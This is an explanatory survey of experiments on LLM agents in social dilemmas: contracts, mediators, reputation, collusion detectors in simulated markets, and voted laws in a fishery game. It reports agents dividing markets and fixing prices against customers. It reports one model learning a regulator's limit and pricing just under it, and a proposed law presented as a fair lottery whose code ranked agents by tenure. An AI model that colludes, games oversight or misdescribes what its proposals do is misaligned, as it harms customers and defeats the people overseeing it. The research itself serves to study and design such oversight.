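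Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found the same in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with nine models, most of them newer. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. But the finding applies only to one-shot games, since Anthropic's models mostly cooperated over ten rounds in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*.

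Kundu and colleagues also told each agent how similarly it and the other player made decisions. Six of the nine models switched to full cooperation once the reported similarity reached between 60% and 80%. This makes some sense, because an agent that expects its partner to copy its choice can expect 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. But GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all at 100%. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random noise, so a false score could lead them to cooperate.

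### How a contract changes the prisoner's dilemma

A contract in *CoopEval* attaches a whole number to each action. A positive number is a payment the player receives from the others for choosing that action, and a negative number is a payment it makes to them. Each agent proposes a contract and then approves as many of the proposals as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random, and it takes effect only if all the agents then sign it. The agents then play the game and are still free to defect.

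Suppose the contract makes a defector pay the other player $t$ points. An agent whose partner cooperates earns 2 by cooperating and $3-t$ by defecting. An agent whose partner defects earns $t$ by cooperating, because it receives the payment, and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is better in both cases if $t$ is greater than 1, so the smallest whole-number payment that works is 2.

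| Your choice, partner's choice | You earn without a contract | You earn if defectors pay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 |

Selfish agents should want to sign, since they can expect 2 points each with the contract and 1 without it. If both cooperate, the contract transfers no points. If someone defects, it only moves points between players, whereas punishment in SanctSim destroyed them. The program makes the transfer itself, so no agent has to volunteer to enforce the contract.

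### Mediators, repeated play and reputation

The agents choose a mediator by the same process of proposals and votes. Each proposal lists the action the mediator will take for each number of players who delegate to it. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the delegator if only one does. An agent that delegates then earns 2 if its partner also delegates, and the same as it would have earned by defecting if its partner plays independently. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better. If the mediator instead cooperated for a lone delegator, the other player could defect and earn 3 points, while the delegator would earn 0.

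Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. A pair plays five rounds on average. Over five rounds, each player earns 10 points if both always cooperate. An agent that defects from the start against a partner who never forgives earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 7. The uncertain ending avoids the last-round problem that weakens punishment in SanctSim.

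Under reputation, agents change partners every round and see a record of how their new partner has behaved. The basic record shows only the partner's own recent games, so an agent that defected to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself. The extended record adds the histories of the partner's earlier opponents, so that an agent can tell punishment from cheating.

### What the theory promises

Tewolde and colleagues proved that, in theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain an outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the game, if such an outcome exists. Contracts and mediators can make that outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium whose threats the players would still want to carry out if another player deviated. Repetition and the extended record can do the same if the game is likely enough to continue. For the basic record, and for the three-round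 histories used in the experiments, the proof establishes only an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

In all the proofs, everyone follows a cooperative plan, and if anyone departs from it, everyone goes back to the bad equilibrium. With contracts, for example, each agent proposes, approves and signs a particular contract and then cooperates, but defects if the group fails to adopt it.

Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. If an agent expects its partner to refuse every contract, signing one has no effect, and its best choice is to defect. The theorem therefore shows only that selfish agents can cooperate under these rules.

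*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gave an earlier, stronger guarantee for contracts. It studied agents that learn by trial and error and can agree to transfer reward to each other. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If contracts can depend on everything that happens and the payments can be large enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. The proposer keeps all the gains beyond what it takes to get the others to accept, so it does best when the total is largest. The outcome is efficient but not very fair, since the others end up no better off than if they had refused. The guarantee fails when two or more agents can make offers, so it doesn't carry over to *CoopEval*, where every agent proposes.

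Christoffersen and colleagues tested the idea in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns nothing. The contract let agents pay whoever removed the waste. Another game was similar to Perolat and colleagues' apple game but without the beam. Its contract required an agent that picked an apple from a sparse patch to compensate the others. Contracts produced far more total reward than selfish learning in nearly all cases. The exception was the patch game with two agents, who had so much space that they hardly got in each other's way. Voluntary gifts did worse than contracts, because a gift that nobody has promised cannot change what it is best for an agent to do before receiving it.

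In the harder games, an ordinary learning algorithm often settled on poor contracts, so the researchers first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts before letting them learn which to propose and accept. The researchers also designed each contract by hand and left the agents to set a single number, such as the price for a piece of waste. Language models can at least read a description of an unfamiliar game and suggest terms for it without being trained on it.

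### How much each mechanism helped

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. The averages in the table come from their paper, and the scores for each game come from applying the same scale to their published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
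| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts have the highest average, but their lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. The two score nearly the same in the prisoner's dilemma, and simple repetition does best in the trust game. The margins of error for the two averages also overlap.

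The public goods game suits contracts because it has three players. A player gives up only half a point by contributing, so a contract that charges non-contributors 1 point makes contributing the best choice whatever the other two do. A mediator usually works only if all three players delegate to it, and GPT-4o and Qwen often did not delegate. The mediators that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 proposed were likely to fail even if everyone was willing to use them.

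Contracts were harder to write for the trust game. The second player gains 10 points by keeping the returns, so a contract has to shift more than 10 points to prevent this, compared with just over 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, and the other models' proposals did so 50% to 67% of the time. But a group needs only one good proposal, and in most games at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

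Reputation worked surprisingly badly. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most models began by free-riding or undercutting at least half the time, so their records looked bad from the start. They then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. The extended record should have helped them recognise justified punishment, but it made the results worse.

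Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the models struggled because they had to interpret a history, whereas a contract states the new payoffs. He adds that the agents had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour, and that a different reputation system might do better. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extended version scored 0.54 when it showed two past rounds, 0.36 with three and 0.41 with four. Such large differences between minor variants are a good reason not to reject reputation systems in general.

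### What happens when better earners spread

People tend to copy or buy whatever earns the most, so a mixture of models is unlikely to stay the same. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and updating the shares 1,000 times. If $x_i$ is model $i$'s share and $f_i$ is its average payoff against the current mixture, its next share is

$$x_i'=\frac{x_i\,e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1 f_j}}.$$

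When one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step. After 100 steps at that advantage, the ratio is about 22,000 times as large.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o scores −0.132, which is worse than universal defection, because it sometimes cooperates with models that never do. As GPT-4o disappears, most of the remaining cooperation disappears too. Willis and colleagues saw something similar when selfish strategies spread through their larger groups.

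Under the mechanisms, selection instead favors models that can use them. Two agents that delegate to a good mediator earn 2 points each, while an agent that stays out earns at most 1, because the mediator defects against it. A model that does well early can also fall behind as the other models' shares change. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started with the second-highest payoff and finished with the second-lowest.

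The near-perfect scores come partly from removing the models that handled the mechanisms worst. The simulation only changes the shares of six fixed models, so none of them can learn a new strategy and no model that is better at exploiting the others can enter. The test also leaves out reputation, because agents under that mechanism change partners every round and the researchers could not calculate what each pairing of models would earn.

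### Trouble for weaker models

GPT-4o scored 0.243 under mediation and 0.450 under contracts, while both versions of Gemini scored above 0.85 under mediation and above 1 under contracts. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts can fail to help even when the problem is easy. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, in which two players do best if both cooperate and neither gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Every other mechanism largely solved it, but with contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen averaged only about 3.5 points out of a possible 5, roughly what they had earned without any mechanism.

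A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have under full cooperation, so some of its points came at the other players' expense. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, compared with 1.5 under full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, though its results varied enormously between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Transfers between players cancel out in the average, so one player can get a bad deal even when the average score is high.

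### Contracts that need interpreting

In *CoopEval*, a program enforces contracts perfectly and for free. It tracks every action and collects every payment. Real courts make mistakes and charge fees. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains only 1 point from mutual cooperation, so an enforcement fee of more than 1 point would make the contract pointless.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts that agents negotiate in conversation. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, and each has chips for only one colour. They can promise to pay for each other's moves, but can also break these promises. On some boards, each copy needs two chips from the other to reach its goal.

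Without a contract, both players finished 61% of the time on these boards. When the program turned their agreement into code and carried it out, both finished 79% of the time. When another model had to interpret the negotiation from scratch on every turn, both finished only 46% of the time.

Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed help with, so the terms negotiated in plain language were no worse. Players still had to trade for the rest, but with the plain-language contract they offered half as many trades and almost always cited the contract when they turned one down. They seem to have assumed that it covered more than it did.

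On boards where only one player needed help, the code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's score. Contracts that instead transferred points at the end were often very one-sided. These results come from six models, most of which played each board only once under each type of contract.

### What a contract cannot see

Even a perfectly enforced contract can't adapt to conditions it doesn't observe. For example, a lake's fish stock might double in some months and grow by only half in others, while the fishing contract has to set one limit for both. A full lake of 100 tons can spare 50 tons in a good month but only 33 in a bad one. A 33-ton limit leaves fish uncaught that could be spared in good months, while a 50-ton limit shrinks the stock in bad ones.

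Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, proved that selfish agents lose something in such cases however cleverly anyone writes the contract. Let $p_{\min}$ be the probability of the least likely situation, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest amount the group loses by missing the best outcome. The average loss is then at least

$$p_{\min}\,\gamma > 0.$$

The theorem assumes that, under any contract the agents could write, someone would sometimes gain by departing from the best outcome. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the theorem's relevance depends on how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues show that it holds when a tempting defection can't be verified or the contract's payments are too small to outweigh the temptation, but not when everything relevant can be verified and payments can be as large as necessary. *CoopEval*'s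 contracts are close to meeting these last two conditions, so their high scores don't conflict with the theorem.

To test this, Huang and colleagues added a hidden choice to the prisoner's dilemma. Agents could cooperate with high or low effort, but the contract could be based only on whether they cooperated. With an enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated about 82% of the time but reached the best joint outcome in only 38.9% of games, because they often chose low effort. This was still clearly better than having no contract, when they never reached it. Agents told to maximise the group's total reached it almost every time. Without the hidden choice, the gap between the two kinds of agent under an enforced contract shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, which could easily be chance.

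Agents also wrote poor contracts when nothing was hidden. In a fishery with predictable growth, they set limits far below the safe catch. The lake lasted longer with these contracts (8.3 months instead of 6.2 for groups of selfish agents), but enforced contracts reduced the total catch. The agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract was clearly inefficient. Unenforced agreements increased the catch, perhaps because the agents could ignore a limit that was too strict.

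A contract can also harm people who have not signed it. In the traveler's dilemma, the two players are sellers, and full cooperation means that both charge the highest price. In a real market, an agreement to do this would be price fixing, but *CoopEval* counts it as a success because the game has no customers.

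## A written ban compared with enforced fines in a market prone to collusion

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preventing agents from cooperating in a market where cooperation is harmful, as in price fixing. The first is a written ban in the agents' prompts, and the second is an automatic detector that can warn, fine and suspend them. Simulated towns whose laws agents can break also allow a comparison of written and enforced rules, but in this market researchers can calculate what competition would look like. The ban made little difference on average. Under the detector, severe collusion fell from half of all runs to one in eighteen.

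### Two firms and two goods

The market follows a model that the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms can each make goods A and B, up to 100 units in total per round. If they make $Q$ units of a good between them, its price in dollars is

$$P = 100-\frac{Q}{2}.$$

One firm makes good A for $40 a unit and good B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If the firms instead divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, the price of both goods rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round.

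This arrangement is itself a social dilemma between the firms. Either firm could also make 20 units of its competitor's good, which would earn it an extra $200 that round and cost the competitor $600. It has a reason to stay out of the competitor's market only if it expects retaliation.

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that LLM firms divide this market without any instruction to collude. The firms could not talk to each other, but they saw recent results and kept notes from one round to the next. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods were worth to customers and what they paid, was about 73% of what it would have been under competition. GPT-4.1 firms also divided the market when their costs differed by only $1. One firm wrote in its notes to watch for "sudden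 retaliation", so at least some of the firms seem to have understood why they should stay out of each other's market.

A line in the prompt may have encouraged the firms to specialise: making little or none of a product "may be justified if this yields more profit". Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a prompt without such a line, and their firms still divided the market.

### The ban and the detector

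Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all models from 2025. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which makes six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs with no rule, 15 with the ban and 15 with the detector, so each regime had 90 runs.

The ban prohibited firms from coordinating their output, dividing the market or holding back production to raise prices. It included a warning that their decisions might be monitored, but firms faced no consequences for ignoring the ban. It also included an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, so a firm that profited from specialising had conflicting instructions.

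The detector is an ordinary program, not a language model. It looks for firms that change their output in step or produce suspiciously similar amounts for several rounds, and for signs that they have divided the market. Its responses escalate:

1. A firm under suspicion receives a warning, which costs nothing.
2. If the pattern continues, the firm pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round. Further violations raise the rate to 75% and then 100%, and the minimum fine is $200.
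3. If the coordination persists, the program can suspend the firm for several rounds, during which it produces nothing.

Firms can also regain good standing. Warnings and suspensions expire, and two clean rounds in a row earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. A firm gets no relief while the market is too concentrated, which in practice means that one firm supplies more than about 77% of a good. Every round, both firms receive a prompt with their current standing and how to recover.

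### How large a fine has to be

Enforcement can deter a selfish firm if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Let $p$ be the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, $S$ the expected cost of that sanction, including sales lost during a suspension, and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding for a round. The condition is

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi.$$

In this market, dividing the goods earns each firm about $356 more a round ($1,800 instead of $1,444). If, as an invented example, the detector fined a colluding firm in half of all rounds, each fine would have to be at least $711 to offset that gain. At the 35% rate, each fine would be $630, so colluding would still be slightly profitable. At 75%, each fine would be $1,350, and the firm would lose money by colluding.

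The condition requires firms to anticipate the fines or learn from them, but not to care about the law or about customers. Early collusion carries little penalty because the first response is only a warning. In runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. By then, a firm that had divided the market from the start would have gained about $1,400.

### Severe collusion in 45, 40 and 5 runs

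Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score combines concentration (how far one firm dominates each good) and specialisation (how unevenly each firm divides its output between the goods). Both are relative to the Nash equilibrium, because competing firms with different costs also specialise somewhat. At that equilibrium, a firm devotes about 64% of its output to the good it produces more cheaply. A run counts as severe if either firm exceeds about 84%.

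| Result over 90 runs | No rule | Written ban | Detector and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mild (1) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

There were 45 severe runs without a rule and 40 with the ban, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop to five with the detector is unlikely to be. Every pairing had a lower mean score with the detector than under either of the other regimes.

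| Firms | No rule | Written ban | Detector and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The average for the ban combines very different results from individual models. Grok's score fell by 0.80, while GPT-5 Mini's rose by 0.67. One possible explanation for the rise is that the ban described market division before GPT-5 Mini had produced the idea itself, but nobody has tested this. The rise could also be due to chance, because each figure averages only 15 runs and scores typically varied by about a point from run to run.

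The detector acted at least once in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. It suspended firms only 12 times and turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24. If the firms had understood the rules and expected enforcement from the start, there should have been far fewer fines, so many seem to have changed course only after the detector penalised them.

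### A divided market is not always an expensive one

The detector measures concentration and specialisation, which also determine the score. A firm that learns to satisfy the detector will therefore improve its score whether or not its customers benefit. The price formula and the firms' costs show how far the score can differ from what customers pay. In each row of the next table, the two firms make equal amounts of their cheaper goods and equal amounts of their more expensive ones.

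| Units of cheaper good, dearer good | Price | Profit per firm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 27 (Nash equilibrium) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60, 0 | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80, 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 30, 30 | $70.00 | $1,500 | 0 |

If both firms make 80 units of one good and 5 of the other, the run counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than they would under competition. This case matters because firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled on roughly these amounts, according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. The last row shows the opposite error. Each firm splits a small output equally between the goods and charges the monopoly price, yet gets a perfect score. The detector might still catch these firms because their outputs are so similar.

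The profits also suggest that many of the divided markets were not expensive for customers. Two competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round, so they would need fewer than 28 rounds to earn $79,829, the average profit per run without a rule. The prompts included up to 30 rounds of history, so the runs probably lasted at least that long. If they did, the average pair earned less than it would have by competing, perhaps because it produced too much or lost money while experimenting. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.63 for these runs, but this figure appears to compare profit from a whole run with competitive profit from a single round.

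Lin and colleagues report that many of the six models in the current version of their study divided the market, but only a few limited production at customers' expense. They also measured consumer surplus, which would be a better test of the sanctions because the detector does not monitor it. The published scores are convincing evidence that the detector made firms specialise less, but not that prices fell. Less specialisation could even be wasteful, because the firm with higher costs then makes more of the units.

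### Fines that came with advice

The firms under the detector also had better information than those under the ban, which was a fixed text. The detector's notices changed every round and showed each firm whether it was under review, how much it had paid and how many clean rounds it still needed. They also included the instruction "Diversify across commodities". A firm that followed this advice would lower its score even if it did not care about the fines.

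Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also tuned the detector's settings. In pilot runs, they discarded versions that failed to reduce severe collusion, tried the best ones on a second family of models and tested small variations of the one that did best. They then fixed the settings and collected new data, so the results do not depend on luck in the pilot runs. But they still compared the best of several enforcement systems with a single wording of the ban, and another wording might have worked better.

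Two more regimes would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. In one, the detector would send the same updates and advice but never take any money. In the other, it would deduct the fines without telling the firms why. If firms specialised less with the notices alone, feedback would explain more of the improvement than deterrence. That would weaken the claim that written rules fail because they have no force, since a ban with exact instructions for complying might work much better.

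Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their two-firm market leaves out contracts, private information and new competitors. They also warn that firms could learn to get around fixed thresholds, and they propose tests with three or more firms and with communication between firms.

### Warnings and hidden fines in a pricing game

An experiment in a different market comes close to the missing comparison. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had LLM sellers set prices instead of quantities. Even with innocuous instructions, the sellers set prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the game with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers and added either a warning or a penalty.

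The warning said that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. The penalty reduced a seller's profit by an amount that depended on how much and how long it had overcharged. Nobody told the sellers about the penalty, and they saw only the profit that remained. Garra searched their notes and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, prices averaged 0.569 with no rule, 0.242 with the warning and 0.080 with the hidden penalty. Prices stayed above the competitive level in all seven runs with no rule, six with the warning and three with the penalty. So a fine can apparently work even when it isn't explained to sellers, and a warning alone can achieve a good part of the effect. Seven runs per condition are too few to say how much better the penalty is. Garra's penalty also depends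 on the measure of success, but this is less of a problem because that measure is the price customers pay.

These figures come from a prompt that told sellers not to undermine profitability. When the prompt instead reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged slightly below the competitive level (−0.166), even without a regulator. Changing the prompt made more difference than either the warning or the penalty.

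### Fines that were too small and bans that worked

Fines had little effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), which used a similar pricing game and a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Another copy of the model acted as a warden and decided the fines. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, firms' profits averaged 0.442 without the warden and 0.393 with it.

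The deterrence condition probably explains this. The fines took only a few percent of the firms' profits, while about 18% of what they earned without fines came from pricing above the competitive level. Collusion would therefore have been profitable even if punishment had been certain. Garra's sellers also paid only about 5% of their profit on average late in the game, but by then they had lowered their prices. By his formula, sellers that kept charging the monopoly price would have lost nearly half of their profit, leaving them worse off than if they had competed.

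A written ban did worse than the fines in the same study. When the prompt told firms to avoid collusion, the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. The firms' profit score fell from 0.442 to 0.188, but this doesn't show that the ban worked, because profits fell when the firms charged so much that they lost sales. Both the firms and their customers ended up worse off. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions, so the small model may have struggled with the longer prompt.

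*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for written bans. Two GPT-5-mini sellers, told to maximise long-term profit, set prices 57% above the competitive level. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, without saying how, their prices fell to 29% below that level, close to the cost of production. Each condition had only five runs, but the change is large, and the same model seemed to collude more under the ban in the Cournot market.

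The ban may be easier to follow in the pricing game, where a seller can avoid collusion by cutting its price. In the Cournot game, a firm choosing quantities of two goods has to work out how much specialisation is normal for its costs. The Cournot ban was also longer and repeated the instruction to maximise profit. Keppo and colleagues object that firms may have no incentive to put such a ban in their prompts, and regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

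The effect of enforcement also depends on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez gave a regulator the power to reject prices or ask for one revision. Rejection brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, while a request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under every form of oversight, because the model learned where the regulator's limit was and priced just under it.

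## Laws the agents vote on, in plenty and in scarcity

In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's extension of the GovSim fishery, five agents write and vote on their own laws, whereas the detector in the Cournot market applied rules that its designers had written and tuned. The laws that pass are binding because the program carries them out. They helped when the lake could feed everyone and made almost no difference when it could not. Two other studies gave groups weaker tools: an elected leader who cannot limit anyone's catch, and voted norms that members enforce by punishing each other.

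### How a law comes into force

An agent still starves if it gets less than 7 tons a round, but payments now count toward that total along with its catch. A law is a short Python program that can limit catches, tax agents, pay them from a shared treasury or remove them from the game. Any agent may propose a law after the group's discussion each round.

1. The program tries the law on a copy of the current world. If the law breaks a basic constraint, such as creating fish from nothing, its author can revise it up to twice.
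2. The agents vote. The ballot shows a one-sentence summary and a list of what the law would change immediately, but not the code.
3. If a majority approves, the program runs the law every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

One of the constraints on laws is that each agent's catch limit and payments must add up to at least 7 tons, which matters a great deal when fish are scarce. Without payments, even the strictest limit that five agents can adopt lets them take 35 tons between them.

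### Three lakes

The lake starts with 100 tons in every setting. In two of those settings, its capacity then falls by up to 15 tons a round until it reaches a floor. As before, the sustainable catch from a full lake is half its capacity.

| Setting | Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 100 | 50 | 35 | +15 |
| Middle | 65 | 32.5 | 35 | −2.5 |
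| Worst | 56 | 28 | 35 | −7 |

In plenty, any limit between 7 and 10 tons per agent feeds everyone and keeps the lake full. In the other two settings, no catch limit can do both by itself. If the lake holds 56 tons and each of the five agents takes 7, they leave 21 tons, which grow to 42. In the second round they leave 7, which grow to 14, and in the third there isn't enough for all five. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups lasted seven rounds in every run of the worst setting and eight in every run of the middle one, with or without laws.

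To survive, a group can either remove a member, since four agents need only 28 tons, or tax the large catches of the first few rounds, while the lake's stock is still large, and distribute the savings later. According to Rehm, all five agents can survive the middle setting, but only if they adapt their catches and save some of the early surplus.

He ran each setting five times with each of eight models, with and without law-making. The main measure is the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

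| Setting | No starvation, no laws | No starvation, voted laws | Average rounds, no laws | Average rounds, voted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 52.5% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| Middle | 5.0% | 5.0% | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Worst | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5 | 8.1 |

The gain in plenty is 9 more successful runs out of 40. This is statistically significant on its own (p = .035), but not after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made (p = .211). The benefit is therefore likely but not firmly established, even in plenty, where the arithmetic is favourable.

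The effect of laws also varied widely between models. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and two Qwen models rose to five out of five, while GPT-5.4 Mini already had five without them. Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one. Mistral Large 3 had none with or without laws, and a catch limit does nothing for agents that starve because they catch too little. Yet 160 of the 226 laws that passed in plenty were catch limits.

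### The laws that would have helped

In the worst setting, the agents did draft laws that would have reduced the number of mouths to feed. They then voted them down.

| Kind of law, worst setting | Proposed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 246 | 81 (33%) |
| Taxes and payments | 227 | 62 (27%) |
| Removal, with the victims named on the ballot | 118 | 2 (2%) |
| Removal, deferred to a later crisis | 29 | 3 (10%) |

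The popular laws could not make up the shortfall. Catch limits conflicted with the 7-ton minimum per agent. The treasury started empty, so payments could only redistribute fish already caught, and less than 35 tons was not enough to give all five agents 7 tons each.

Of the 118 removal laws with identified targets, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, and only one of these passed. Agents due for removal voted for such laws 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time, although they had the most to gain. Nearly all removal laws were written as general rules rather than naming agents, so an agent might learn only from the trial run that its own proposal would remove it. Agents in this situation voted for their own proposals 19% of the time, compared with 66% when the trial run showed that others would be removed instead.

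The size of these removals is probably due to delay. If five agents keep taking 7 tons each from the 56-ton lake, the number of agents it can support falls quickly.

| Stock | Sustainable catch | Agents it can feed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 28 | 4 |
| 42 | 21 | 3 |
| 14 | 7 | 1 |

A group has to lose one member if it acts at once and four if it waits two rounds. All seven runs with a first removal in the opening three rounds lasted to the end without starvation, compared with only one of the six runs where the first removal came in the seventh round or later. Rehm cautions that early action may just be a sign of a healthier run, but the larger losses required after a delay are a good reason to think that timing itself matters.

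Only one of the 40 runs with voted laws in the worst setting succeeded, because of a law passed late in the run. A Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed removing four of the five members, including itself, and three of those four voted for it. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code sorted the agents by how long they had been in the game.

This run counts as a full success because Rehm's measure does not treat a removed agent as starved. A group that finishes with one member scores the same as a group that keeps all five. In the worst setting, readers therefore need to see the score alongside the number of agents left.

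### More thought, more fish or fewer voters

Rehm separately tested three changes in the worst setting: letting the models reason longer, starting the treasury with 100 tons, and letting one agent enact laws without a vote. The third column below covers only runs that lasted all twelve rounds, and its figures are calculated from his published averages.

| Worst setting | No starvation | Agents left at the end | Laws enacted per run | Removal laws enacted |
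|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5 of 147 |
| Longer reasoning | 27.5% | 2.2 | 10.6 | 47 of 156 |
| Stocked treasury | 27.5% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5 of 49 |
| One lawmaker | 15.0% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 32 of 32 |

Longer reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 successful runs out of 40. With longer reasoning, the agents passed 62% of proposals instead of 24%, including nine times as many removal laws. Their groups survived by shrinking, and on average just over two members were left at the end. With the treasury, groups didn't need to shrink, because its 100 tons could cover a shortfall of 7 tons a round for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game. Agents proposed only a third as many removal laws, and the groups that lasted kept more than four of their five members.

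The treasury and longer reasoning also helped different models. Only Sonnet 4.5 succeeded under both. In the worst setting, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano never proposed a removal law under the ordinary majority vote. With longer reasoning, they passed 34 removal laws between them and succeeded in three runs each. Qwen 3.5 Flash kept all five agents alive in every run with a treasury, but with longer reasoning its groups lasted only 2.8 rounds on average. The average across models for longer reasoning may be too low, because the service that ran Mistral Large 3 did not support it.

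The treasury makes fish less scarce, so rules explain only part of its success. But agents can't use the reserve until they pass a law to distribute it. GPT-5.4 Nano's agents never proposed a valid law in the treasury runs, and their groups lasted an average of 3.4 rounds despite having 100 tons in reserve. Across all models, nine groups with a treasury never passed a law, and all nine failed.

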